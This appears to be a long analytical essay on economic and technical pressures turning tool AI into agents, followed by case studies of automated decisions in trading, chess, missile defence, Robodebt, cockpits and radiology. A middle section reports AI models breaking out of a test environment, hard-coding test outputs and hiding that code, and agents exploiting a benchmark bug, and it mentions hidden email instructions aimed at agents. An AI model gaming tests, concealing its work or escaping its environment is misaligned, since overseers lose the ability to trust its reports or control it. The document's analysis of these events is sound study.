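Businesses that buy AI agents mostly want a job done sooner or for less money. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised), Gwern Branwen argues that this demand is enough to make tool AI unstable, because users will keep turning their tools into agents or lose to rivals who do. Gwern's economic reason is that agents deliver results, while tools provide only advice, which has no effect until a person acts on it. The technical reason is that systems become more capable, even at answering questions, when they can choose their own data, computation and experiments.

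### Results instead of advice

Gwern points out that a driver who consults Google Maps wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving, and that an investor would rather have the profit than an excellent tip to hold a share for a few microseconds.

YouTube's recommendation system once predicted which video a viewer would watch next. Engineers then retrained it to take account of what viewers did later, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. According to Gwern, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". The system was still formally an adviser, since viewers clicked on each video themselves, but its reward now depended on how they behaved afterwards, as with Drexler's medical adviser that learns to frighten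 its patients.

Gwern suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, has become a "secret agent". Drivers who follow its routes change the traffic, and sometimes worsen it when the app sends too many of them down the same street. If Google also tests different versions on its users and keeps whichever gets more use, the software as a whole adapts towards a goal that no driver chose. Gwern infers this testing from how Google generally works and does not document it for Maps.

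A person who has to approve each step also limits how fast the whole process can run. Gwern relies here on Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers use to work out how much they gain by speeding up one part of a program:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this formula, p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes. Suppose an AI system takes an hour to prepare an insurance settlement and a person takes another hour to check it, so p is 0.5. If the AI system becomes ten times faster, S is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The job now takes 66 minutes, of which the check still takes 60. Dropping the check would now make the job eleven times as fast, whereas before the improvement it would have made it only twice as fast.

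Amdahl's law concerns the time one job takes. An insurer with a thousand claims can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, so slow review costs it money but doesn't limit how many claims it settles in a day. Extra staff don't help in high-frequency trading, where a single response has to come within a fraction of a second. Most office work is like the insurer's, so the cost of review matters more there than its speed.

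People can also direct a process without slowing it down. Drexler distinguishes participation, in which people carry out steps of the work and may delay it, from guidance, which sets its objectives, and monitoring, which lets them intervene. He was writing about AI research, but the distinction also applies to the insurer. Its managers could write the settlement rules and read a sample of settlements every Friday without delaying any claim, and they could halt the system if they disliked what they saw. They would control the policy but not the individual decisions. Amdahl's law is therefore a good argument against having people approve every step, but not against human direction in general.

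### When a firm keeps its reviewer

A firm that cares only about money will keep a reviewer as long as

error rate × share of errors caught × loss the firm bears per error > cost of review per case.

The figures below are illustrative, with each review costing $2.

| Situation | Error rate | Errors caught | Loss the firm bears | Saving per case | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 50% | $1,000 | $5 | Stays |
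| The machine improves | 0.2% | 50% | $1,000 | $1 | Goes |
| Customers bear four fifths of the loss | 1% | 50% | $200 | $1 | Goes |
| The reviewer misses more | 1% | 10% | $1,000 | $1 | Goes |
| Each case is larger | 0.2% | 50% | $50,000 | $50 | Stays |

When the machine improves, dismissing the reviewer is reasonable, since the firm would otherwise pay $2 to prevent $1 of harm. When customers bear most of the loss, dismissing the reviewer makes society worse off, because the $2 review still prevents $5 of harm per case and the firm ignores $4 of it. A law that made the firm pay for the whole loss would lead it to keep the reviewer. The last row may help explain why the European banks that supervisors consulted sometimes automate small retail loans but otherwise use AI to support human decisions.

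Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer at the starting point wrongly reverses one correct result in 200, and each of these reversals costs $1,000, her mistakes almost exactly cancel the $5 she saves per result. Gwern expects this to happen to most overseers eventually, as they lose their skills and the machine gets better.

Rare disasters, however, give firms a reason to keep human reviewers. Suppose one case in a million would cost $10 million, and a reviewer would catch half of these. Preventing those losses is worth $5 a case, enough to justify keeping her even if the machine made no ordinary errors. But a firm with only $1 million in assets would go bankrupt after paying that much, so the same protection is worth only 50 cents a case to its owners. Small firms that handle dangerous work therefore have the weakest reason to keep human checks.

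Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but says that "the pressure will always be there". The rule suggests that this pressure applies only to some kinds of work. Where a firm has to pay for its errors and reviewers catch enough of them, competition favours keeping the reviewers, because a rival that drops them will have higher costs. As machines improve, competition will favour keeping reviewers in fewer kinds of work.

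### Whether agency makes AI more capable

Even a company without rivals would want accurate AI, and Gwern argues that accuracy itself depends on agency. The essay uses the word broadly, for choices at several levels:

- While it computes an answer, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep working.
- During training, it can choose which examples to learn from, or ask for new ones.
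- When engineers design a network, another program can try out many possible layouts for it.
- In the outside world, a system can run experiments and learn from the results.

Choosing what to learn from can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug kills a certain bacterium. If it tests doses at random, it will usually need several hundred tests. If it starts in the middle and halves the remaining range after each result, ten tests are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern cites a general result of this kind for a simple learning problem, in which the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε is proportional to 1/ε if they are random, but only to log(1/ε) if they are well chosen.

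Sometimes a system can hardly learn without acting. Recordings of a robot arm moving at random would contain almost no successful grips, so a program could not learn to grip by studying them alone, but it would learn by trying its best guess and adjusting after each miss. Records of human behaviour also have gaps. Programs that learned Go only from human games could respond badly to moves so poor that no competent player had tried them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

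Much of this agency takes no decisions away from people. Even a network that only translates text selects which words to focus on. In the laboratory, a program could name each dose and a technician could run the ten tests, much as people would run the experiments that Scientist AI proposed. A person becomes an obstacle only when there are millions of quick tests, which is the economic argument about speed again. AlphaGo practised inside a computer, and the finished program could display its moves for a person to play.

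Language models at first looked like evidence against Gwern's argument. GPT-3 and the original GPT-4 got most of their knowledge by predicting the next piece of text in a fixed collection, without running experiments. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which revisits his earlier report, Drexler took this to show that AI systems "can learn without striving and acting". In a later note to his essay, Gwern instead stresses how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text, and counts learning by imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning.

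Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning. For example, a model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem, a checker tests the final answer, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. With tools, the model can also run a program, read the error message and try again. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might advance beyond human level, lists reinforcement learning and tool use among the components developers have added to plain text prediction. It also suggests that data from a model's own interactions may make up for a shortage of good human text.

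This supports Gwern's technical argument, because trial and error did improve the models' answers. It doesn't show that a capable model has to act once training is over, since a company can still give it no tools and only let it answer questions. But the training that produces the best answers also teaches much of what an agent needs, such as recovering from a failed step. Whether the model is a tool or an agent then depends on what the company allows it to do, which is easy to change. The improvement from trial and error is also a reason to expect Scientist AI to lag behind, because its designers refuse to reward it for success.

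### An agent can always do nothing

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to take no action except to answer. Where action is useless, it can match the tool, and where action helps, it can do better. In mathematical terms, if the set of tools T is part of the set of agents A, and V measures how well a system performs, then

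max V over A ≥ max V over T.

The inequality is correct, but it compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern partly concedes this by adding that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time to benefit from its experiments. The agents people can actually buy sometimes act when they should not. Suppose letting an agent pay for flights saves a traveller $10 worth of time per trip, but one booking in a hundred is a mistake that costs her $1,500. On average she loses $5 a trip, and would do better with a program that only showed her the flights, provided she noticed the mistakes before paying. An ideal agent would not book in those cases, but it would have to be able to identify them.

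The proof also assumes that V does not change when a system gains the ability to act. If an agent sends a patient the wrong medicine, its maker may be liable in a way that the publisher of a medical handbook is not. Other people may also behave differently towards a system that can act. Some shops put up signs telling robbers that the staff cannot open the safe, because there is no point in threatening a cashier who can't. Similarly, an attacker who hides instructions in an email gains more from fooling an agent that can move money than from fooling a program that can only summarise the message. Genewein and colleagues list this vulnerability among the problems that have eased but might still require major changes in how developers build AI. Until developers fix it, a bank may reasonably pay more for a system that can take fewer actions.

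Genewein and colleagues treat the relation between tools and agents much as Gwern does. They regard an oracle that answers questions in a persistent world as an agent that acts only by producing text. Even an oracle that aimed only to predict accurately would have an incentive to make the world, or its users' questions, more predictable. LawZero tries to remove that incentive with its rule that training may never reward the effects of an answer.

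They nevertheless accept that high intelligence can in theory be separated from agency, but they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents because there is economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, both in training and in use. Their employer develops such agents, so they are well placed to see this pressure, but they mention it only briefly and do not estimate how strong it is or where it might fail.

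### Bounded services

Drexler disputes that competition favours agents with broad goals of their own. Customers pay for a service, such as a spacecraft design or a ride across town, and no single service needs every ability an AI system could have. In his view, military and economic competition create demand for good services but not for an open-ended agent that provides all of them. With separate services, a buyer can also test and replace each one, and ask a competing service to look for faults in its work.

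He agrees that competition will push people to hand fast decisions to machines, but he expects people to keep making the slower, larger ones. He reasons that if an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for an immediate response to an attack.

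This is persuasive for a board that spends a month on a merger. It is less persuasive for a leader short of time, who Drexler suggests could scan a menu of options and make a "quick, gut choice". The system would already have done much of the deciding by leaving out most of the possibilities and describing the rest. People stay in charge with Drexler's menus only if they have the time and knowledge to ask for an option that isn't listed.

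In *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), an investor compares AI systems with corporations. The investor owns shares in many companies and doesn't try very hard to predict how much each will spend on research, but uses rules of thumb that reward them for maximising future profits. This gives the companies an open-ended goal of the kind Drexler would keep from AI services. Supervising them more closely would cost too much, and the investor expects people to be tempted to treat AI the same way. The comparison makes AI agents look better than it should in one respect, because a company consists of people who can object to what it does and who have to obey the law.

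Drexler has partly revised his position. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises his 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt to many tasks. In his own review, Drexler admits that he had expected specialised systems, and that language models make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He now thinks such agents will probably be developed. But he still knows of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a collection of limited ones, and he blames the ambition to build one partly on inertia and "bragging rights". He also still thinks a single agent would be harder to build than an equally capable collection, although he says language models have significantly weakened one of his arguments for this.

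A buyer who wants to make money by any legal means, and has no particular product in mind, does have a reason to want an open-ended agent, because they can't specify the service in advance. Drexler acknowledges that people may build agents to maximise money and that these would pose particularly difficult problems.

### Whether skill brings drive

Gwern and Drexler mostly discuss what people will choose to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think developers may get agents whether or not they choose to build them. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems become more driven as training makes them more effective. They say that because training rewards results, developers can't make a system docile just by wanting it to be.

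Their examples are of models that got past obstacles in ways nobody had asked for. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment when a test was faulty. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it moved such code into other files, as if to hide it. No one at Anthropic wanted this, but training had rewarded the model for passing the tests, even when it did so by cheating that went undetected.

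Drexler's account of training suggests the opposite, that more training makes a system more narrowly focused. If developers reward a system for finishing a limited task with little time and computing power, training will tend to remove anything it does outside the task, because that wastes both. For example, making plans for next year would not help a program translate a document.

Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the task. A month-long software project presents many more obstacles than translating a page, and a system that gives up at the first one will score badly. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing exponentially, as measured by the research organisation METR, and that longer tasks require more initiative. If so, companies that want AI to do longer tasks will train it to be persistent, even if they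 don't intend to.

An agent can persist in a task without having goals beyond it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating looks more like a shortcut to finishing the job than a plan for afterwards. Agents in a group may also behave differently from one another. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others did the same. But some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. These examples are good evidence that skilled systems do things their users did not ask for, but weaker evidence that skill by itself produces lasting goals.

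### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose control through competition even if every AI system did as its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, labour income equals about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. People also exert control deliberately, through means such as votes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it disappear.

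Like Gwern, Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that give AI more authority. As firms and workers come to expect automation, they spend less on training people, which makes automation harder to avoid. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so ordinary consumers have less influence. Governments that depend on taxes from AI companies have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. People may remain comfortable throughout, with the economy growing and elections taking place on schedule.

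Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may not restrain the companies, because companies can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Some remedies could also create a new dependence. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state gains economic power over its voters.

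Norway complicates the comparison with oil states. It earns a lot from oil and gas but is still among the most democratic countries, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found the oil. That suggests institutions can survive when a government becomes less dependent on its citizens, even if that dependence helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the police, so it has never faced the situation they describe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A long pause in that progress would give voters and legislators time to respond while governments still depended on them.

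The argument is strongest for competition between states. A legislature can make every insurer pay for its errors, which changes the calculation about reviewers for all of them at once, but rival armies have no common legislature to do the same. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Allan Dafoe, one of their co-authors, on "military–economic adaptationism", the idea that states which adopt technologies that increase their power tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse lose influence or disappear. If that is right, governments may hand over military decisions to AI for the same reason the bank director adopts a scoring model she dislikes.

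Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Company records would probably understate AI's share of decisions, because they name the manager who signed off on each one.

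## Who ended up deciding when earlier work was automated

After a disaster, official investigators can question staff and read computer logs, which sometimes lets them find out what company records leave out, including whether the person who formally decided had any real say. Such inquiries have covered share trading, air defence and Australian welfare payments, and tournament results provide evidence for chess. In all four fields, machines took over decisions that people used to make, whereas pilots and radiologists have so far kept most of theirs.

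The rival views predict different patterns. If Gwern is right about competition, machines should take over wherever they are faster or cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to keep control where failures are visible and expensive. Ellul would expect the measurably better method to prevail everywhere, regardless of the law.

Six cases are too few to settle who ends up deciding when work is automated, and they are not a representative sample. Governments investigate failures, so disasters are overrepresented among the well-documented cases. The switch to lifts without operators, for example, did not lead to a royal commission. The cases therefore make automation look more dangerous than it usually is, but they still help show who could have stopped the machine.

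### Share trading

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, left one narrow task to a program called SMARS. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges that could fill them. Electronic markets move too fast for a person to do this well. Knight's staff wrote the program's rules and could disconnect it.

On August 1, 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing new software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how. A technician had put the new code on only seven of the program's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when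 an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the old function again. So when orders reached the eighth server that morning, it kept trading after they were complete. It turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated such messages as alarms. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account. Their screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, gave no warning when the position passed it, and lagged when trading was heavy. While the program was still trading, the technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

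Nobody could have approved each order at 1,500 a second. The SEC pointed to slower decisions that people could have made well. A second technician could have checked the installation, and managers could have written down when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC also criticised Knight for lacking automatic controls to block further orders once the firm's exposure passed a limit set by people. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule that requires such controls.

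Knight bore most of the loss, and within a year it merged with another trading firm, GETCO. But brokers did not go back to handling orders by hand, because a human reviewer would catch almost nothing at the speed of automated trading.

### Chess

A chess player who consults a computer can ignore its advice at any time, and no law or employer dictates the choice. That makes chess the clearest test of how long a person continues to improve a machine's results.

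IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The machines had removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later attributed their success to a better way of working with the machines. The amateurs knew which program to trust in which kind of position, and when to make it search deeper.

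That skill gradually lost its value. In a 2014 tournament open to both, human-computer teams won more games than programs playing alone, 53 to 42. In a similar event in 2017, a program playing alone came first. People probably stopped making the teams stronger at tournament speeds around then, but the date is uncertain because there were few such events and the entrants' computers differed. Correspondence players, who may take days over a move and use programs, now draw almost all their games at the highest level, so it is hard for anyone to show an advantage.

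The human contribution thus lasted about twenty years after a machine first beat the chess champion, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to compare AI with people who use it. But it ended without any pressure from employers or loss of human skill. People still choose every move in ordinary tournaments, but only because the rules forbid computer help. Spectators want to see people play, so human decisions are the purpose of these tournaments.

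### The Patriot missile system

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to work through each step of an interception. But the Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley warned the Army in 1992 that its reliance on the automatic mode would lead to trouble.

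On the night of March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, so the aircraft did not respond to the battery's query. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the soldiers did not have a full picture of the airspace.

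The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. A person launched the missile, but in practice the computer came close to making the decision, because the crew had little information with which to contradict it. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

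Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a battery could fire. Then interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to ready their launchers, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired as soon as its launcher was ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. Hawley says the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The human check failed because the officer did not realize what the order would do.

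Hawley counts these two mistakes among 11 engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one. It also reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The error rate is therefore high as a share of engagements but very low as a share of flights. People made a similar mistake in the same war, when the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy one.

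After the second shootdown, the Air Force took back the authority to fire, so Patriot crews needed its specific permission even in self-defence. This is good evidence that an organisation can reclaim a decision from a machine. But Hawley thinks the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is coming. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

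Explanations of the shootdowns differ. Hawley stresses the Army's short training and rote drills, and calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces the accident, along with three other military cases, to how armed forces buy and develop software. The two accounts are compatible. Hawley also complains that the automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement, which was a design decision, and the Defense Science Board asked for new software and displays as well as new training. Feenberg would say that different engineering could have left more of the decision with people.

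### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian programme for recovering welfare overpayments. Unlike share trading and missile defence, it involved no rivals and no hurry.

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, officials compared welfare recipients' declared earnings with tax records and picked about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), an officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From 2015, the government removed most of this work to save money. A computer compared the records, and the government sent recipients letters telling them to explain any discrepancy online. If a recipient didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year, and calculated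 a debt. By late 2016, the government was sending 20,000 notices a week.

The arithmetic was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. Averaging gives her A$500 for every fortnight, so she appears to have earned money while claiming to have none. The law based payments on what people had actually earned in each fortnight. The government's lawyers had raised the problem in 2014, but the proposal sent to the cabinet did not mention averaging.

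In principle, recipients could override the computer by producing payslips, but the reviews went back about five years, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had reviewed.

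Tribunal members overruled Robodebt in individual cases, cancelling debts because averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed money, but the department corrected those cases and continued with the rest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in 2017 that the debts were accurate on the available information. The government changed course only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off other debts. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's eventual cost to the government at A$565 million.

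An instrumentalist has a strong case here, because ministers wanted savings, officials concealed a legal problem, and a simple calculation ran as instructed. The Royal Commission's harshest words, "dishonesty and collusion", were about people. But IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that the removal of "the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Officers working by hand could not have pursued people at fifty times the old rate, and some would probably have noticed that the debts were wrong. The case also resembles Winner's account of measurement. The department had the tax office's yearly income figure, so it stopped looking for the fortnightly figure the law required.

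The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, public access to the rules behind them and a body to audit them. Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, reports that the government accepted all of the recommendations, at least in principle. The law professor Terry Carney, whose criticism of averaging had helped to expose the problem, writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons why such schemes arise.

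Recent evidence supports him. In October 2026 the Ombudsman criticised the software that Australia uses to assess older people for care. Unlike Robodebt, which removed the officers, this system kept trained assessors. But according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), they could not change its result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

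### Airline cockpits

In the 1950s a long-distance airliner might have five people on the flight deck: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment gradually replaced the last three. American pilots' unions fought to keep a third crew member until 1981, when a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of airliners safely. The pilots were powerful enough to delay the change, but couldn't prevent it once a body that both sides accepted had judged it safe.

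The two remaining pilots leave much of the flying to the autopilot. They can disconnect it, but they can't overrule every automated system. On Airbus airliners since the A320, computers normally prevent pilots from banking or climbing too steeply. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings. Both crews tried to counter it and failed, and 346 people died.

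Manufacturers and airlines have since looked into flying with fewer pilots. Under one proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would stay at the controls for long parts of the cruise while the other rested, probably outside the flight deck. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says the purpose is to let crews work longer flights, and that the industry's next step would be flying with only one pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency cited the industry's needs and possible gains in safety and efficiency as reasons for studying the idea.

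The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the study. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes its June 2025 conclusion that nobody could currently show that the reduced crew would be as safe as a normal one. A lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. The regulator has only postponed the change, so the headline of AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) overstates the finding. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the regulator wants to see first, including systems that monitor the pilot's health and manage the workload. Pilots' unions welcomed the delay, partly to protect jobs, but the safety conclusion came from an outside research centre.

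Airlines compete on price and would save money with fewer pilots. They still fly with two because the law, like the steamboat rules, applies to every competitor. But the two-pilot requirement depends on evidence about safety. If engineers build a system that performs as well as a second pilot, the same standard will allow airlines to fly with one.

### Radiology

In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that AI would do better within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026.

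Demand for radiologists rose instead. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Vacancies were also at record levels, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Demand rose even though US regulators had by then cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

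Mousa gives several reasons. Many models detect only one condition in one kind of scan, and perform worse in hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Insurers have been reluctant to cover diagnoses that no doctor has checked. Radiologists also have other work, such as advising other doctors and talking to patients, and one study found that they spent only 36% of their time reading images. And when reading becomes faster, hospitals tend to order more scans. The models' limits will probably be the first of these reasons to weaken, because AI is improving faster than insurance contracts or medical law are changing.

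Radiologists' work has changed more than their numbers. In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the final results of a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, software first scored the images for risk, and most of those with low scores went to only one radiologist. Earlier results had shown that this cut readings by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common than with normal reading. A radiologist still read every image, but the software's score determined whether a second one did.

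The Lithuanian company Oxipit has had European certification since 2022 for software that reports on some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists kept their jobs and still made most diagnoses, but machines began to take over the easiest cases, much as banks automated small retail loans first.

### What separates the cases

The six cases differ in several ways at once.

| Case | Time to decide | Possible cost of an error | Ease of checking | Who bears most of the loss | Law | Profession |
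|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Under a second | The firm's survival | Only afterwards | The firm | Allows automation within limits | Weak |
| Chess teams | Minutes to days | A game | Hard once the program is stronger | The team | No obstacle | None |
| Patriot | About a minute | Lives | Rarely possible in time | Aircrews and troops | Human control, but undefined | Crews weak |
| Robodebt | Weeks | Thousands of dollars each | Easy with payslips | Welfare recipients | Actual earnings, but ignored | Officers weak |
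| Cockpit | Seconds to hours | Hundreds of lives | The other pilot checks | Passengers and crew | Requires two pilots | Strong |
| Radiology | Minutes to days | A missed disease | Often slow | Patients | Usually requires a doctor | Strong |

People could not approve each trade, and had so little influence over the Patriot, because the decisions had to be made so quickly. Speed doesn't explain chess or Robodebt, where there was plenty of time. So a need for great speed may be enough to move a decision to a machine, but decisions also move to machines without it.

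The harm an error can do hardly explains who ended up deciding, because both a Patriot and an airliner can kill people. Ease of checking explains no more. Robodebt's debts were the easiest to check, since an officer could have telephoned the employer, but the department stopped checking to save money. Who bears the loss matters in some cases. Pilots share their passengers' danger, while the officials who ran Robodebt owed nothing if it was wrong. But Knight paid for its own mistake, and trading remained automated.

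Law and professional power best distinguish the cases where people stayed from those where they didn't. In both cases where people stayed, the law or insurers required a qualified person, and an organised profession had the standing to object to changes. Australian law also required the department to use actual earnings, and US policy required "positive human control" of the Patriot, a term Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. Those rules weren't enough because nobody had the power to enforce them before the harm occurred.

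Whether people kept a decision depended largely on whether the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to remove them or on those who disagreed with the machine. Anyone who wants to fly with one pilot has to show a regulator that it is as safe as flying with two, and people have kept that decision. Under Robodebt, a recipient had to prove that she owed nothing, with payslips she might have thrown away. A Patriot crew had about a minute to find a reason to doubt the computer. In both of those cases, people lost the decision. Chess is the exception, since nobody had to prove anything and players found that they won more often by deferring to the computer.

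This conclusion is tentative because there are only two cases in which people stayed. Pilots and radiologists have strong professions and legal protection, but their mistakes can also kill people and their jobs involve much more than the automated task, so any of these could be why they stayed. Smaller aircraft offer a partial test, since American law allows some cargo planes and business jets to fly with a single pilot, and the small propeller planes that carry parcels to regional airports for FedEx often do. That suggests airliners have a second pilot more because of the law than because of the nature of flying, although legislators may be stricter with airliners because many more people would die in a crash.

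## When human approval stops being a decision

Engineers say a human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Tool AI needs that person to examine what the system produces and sometimes reject it. The law can keep a person in place, which is why airlines still fly with two pilots, but it can't make that person decide anything.

A loan officer who has to sign each refusal needs enough time to open the file, information that doesn't come from the score, such as payslips, and the skill to notice when the two disagree. The bank also has to let her overrule the score, and she has to be willing to do it, knowing that her manager may ask about any loan that goes bad. If any of these is missing, her signature is a formality. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked time and information. Australia's aged-care assessors had the training to spot a wrong result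 but no power to change it.

### Students in a flight simulator

Much of the research on how well people check machines goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Aviation Today (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched four gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate.

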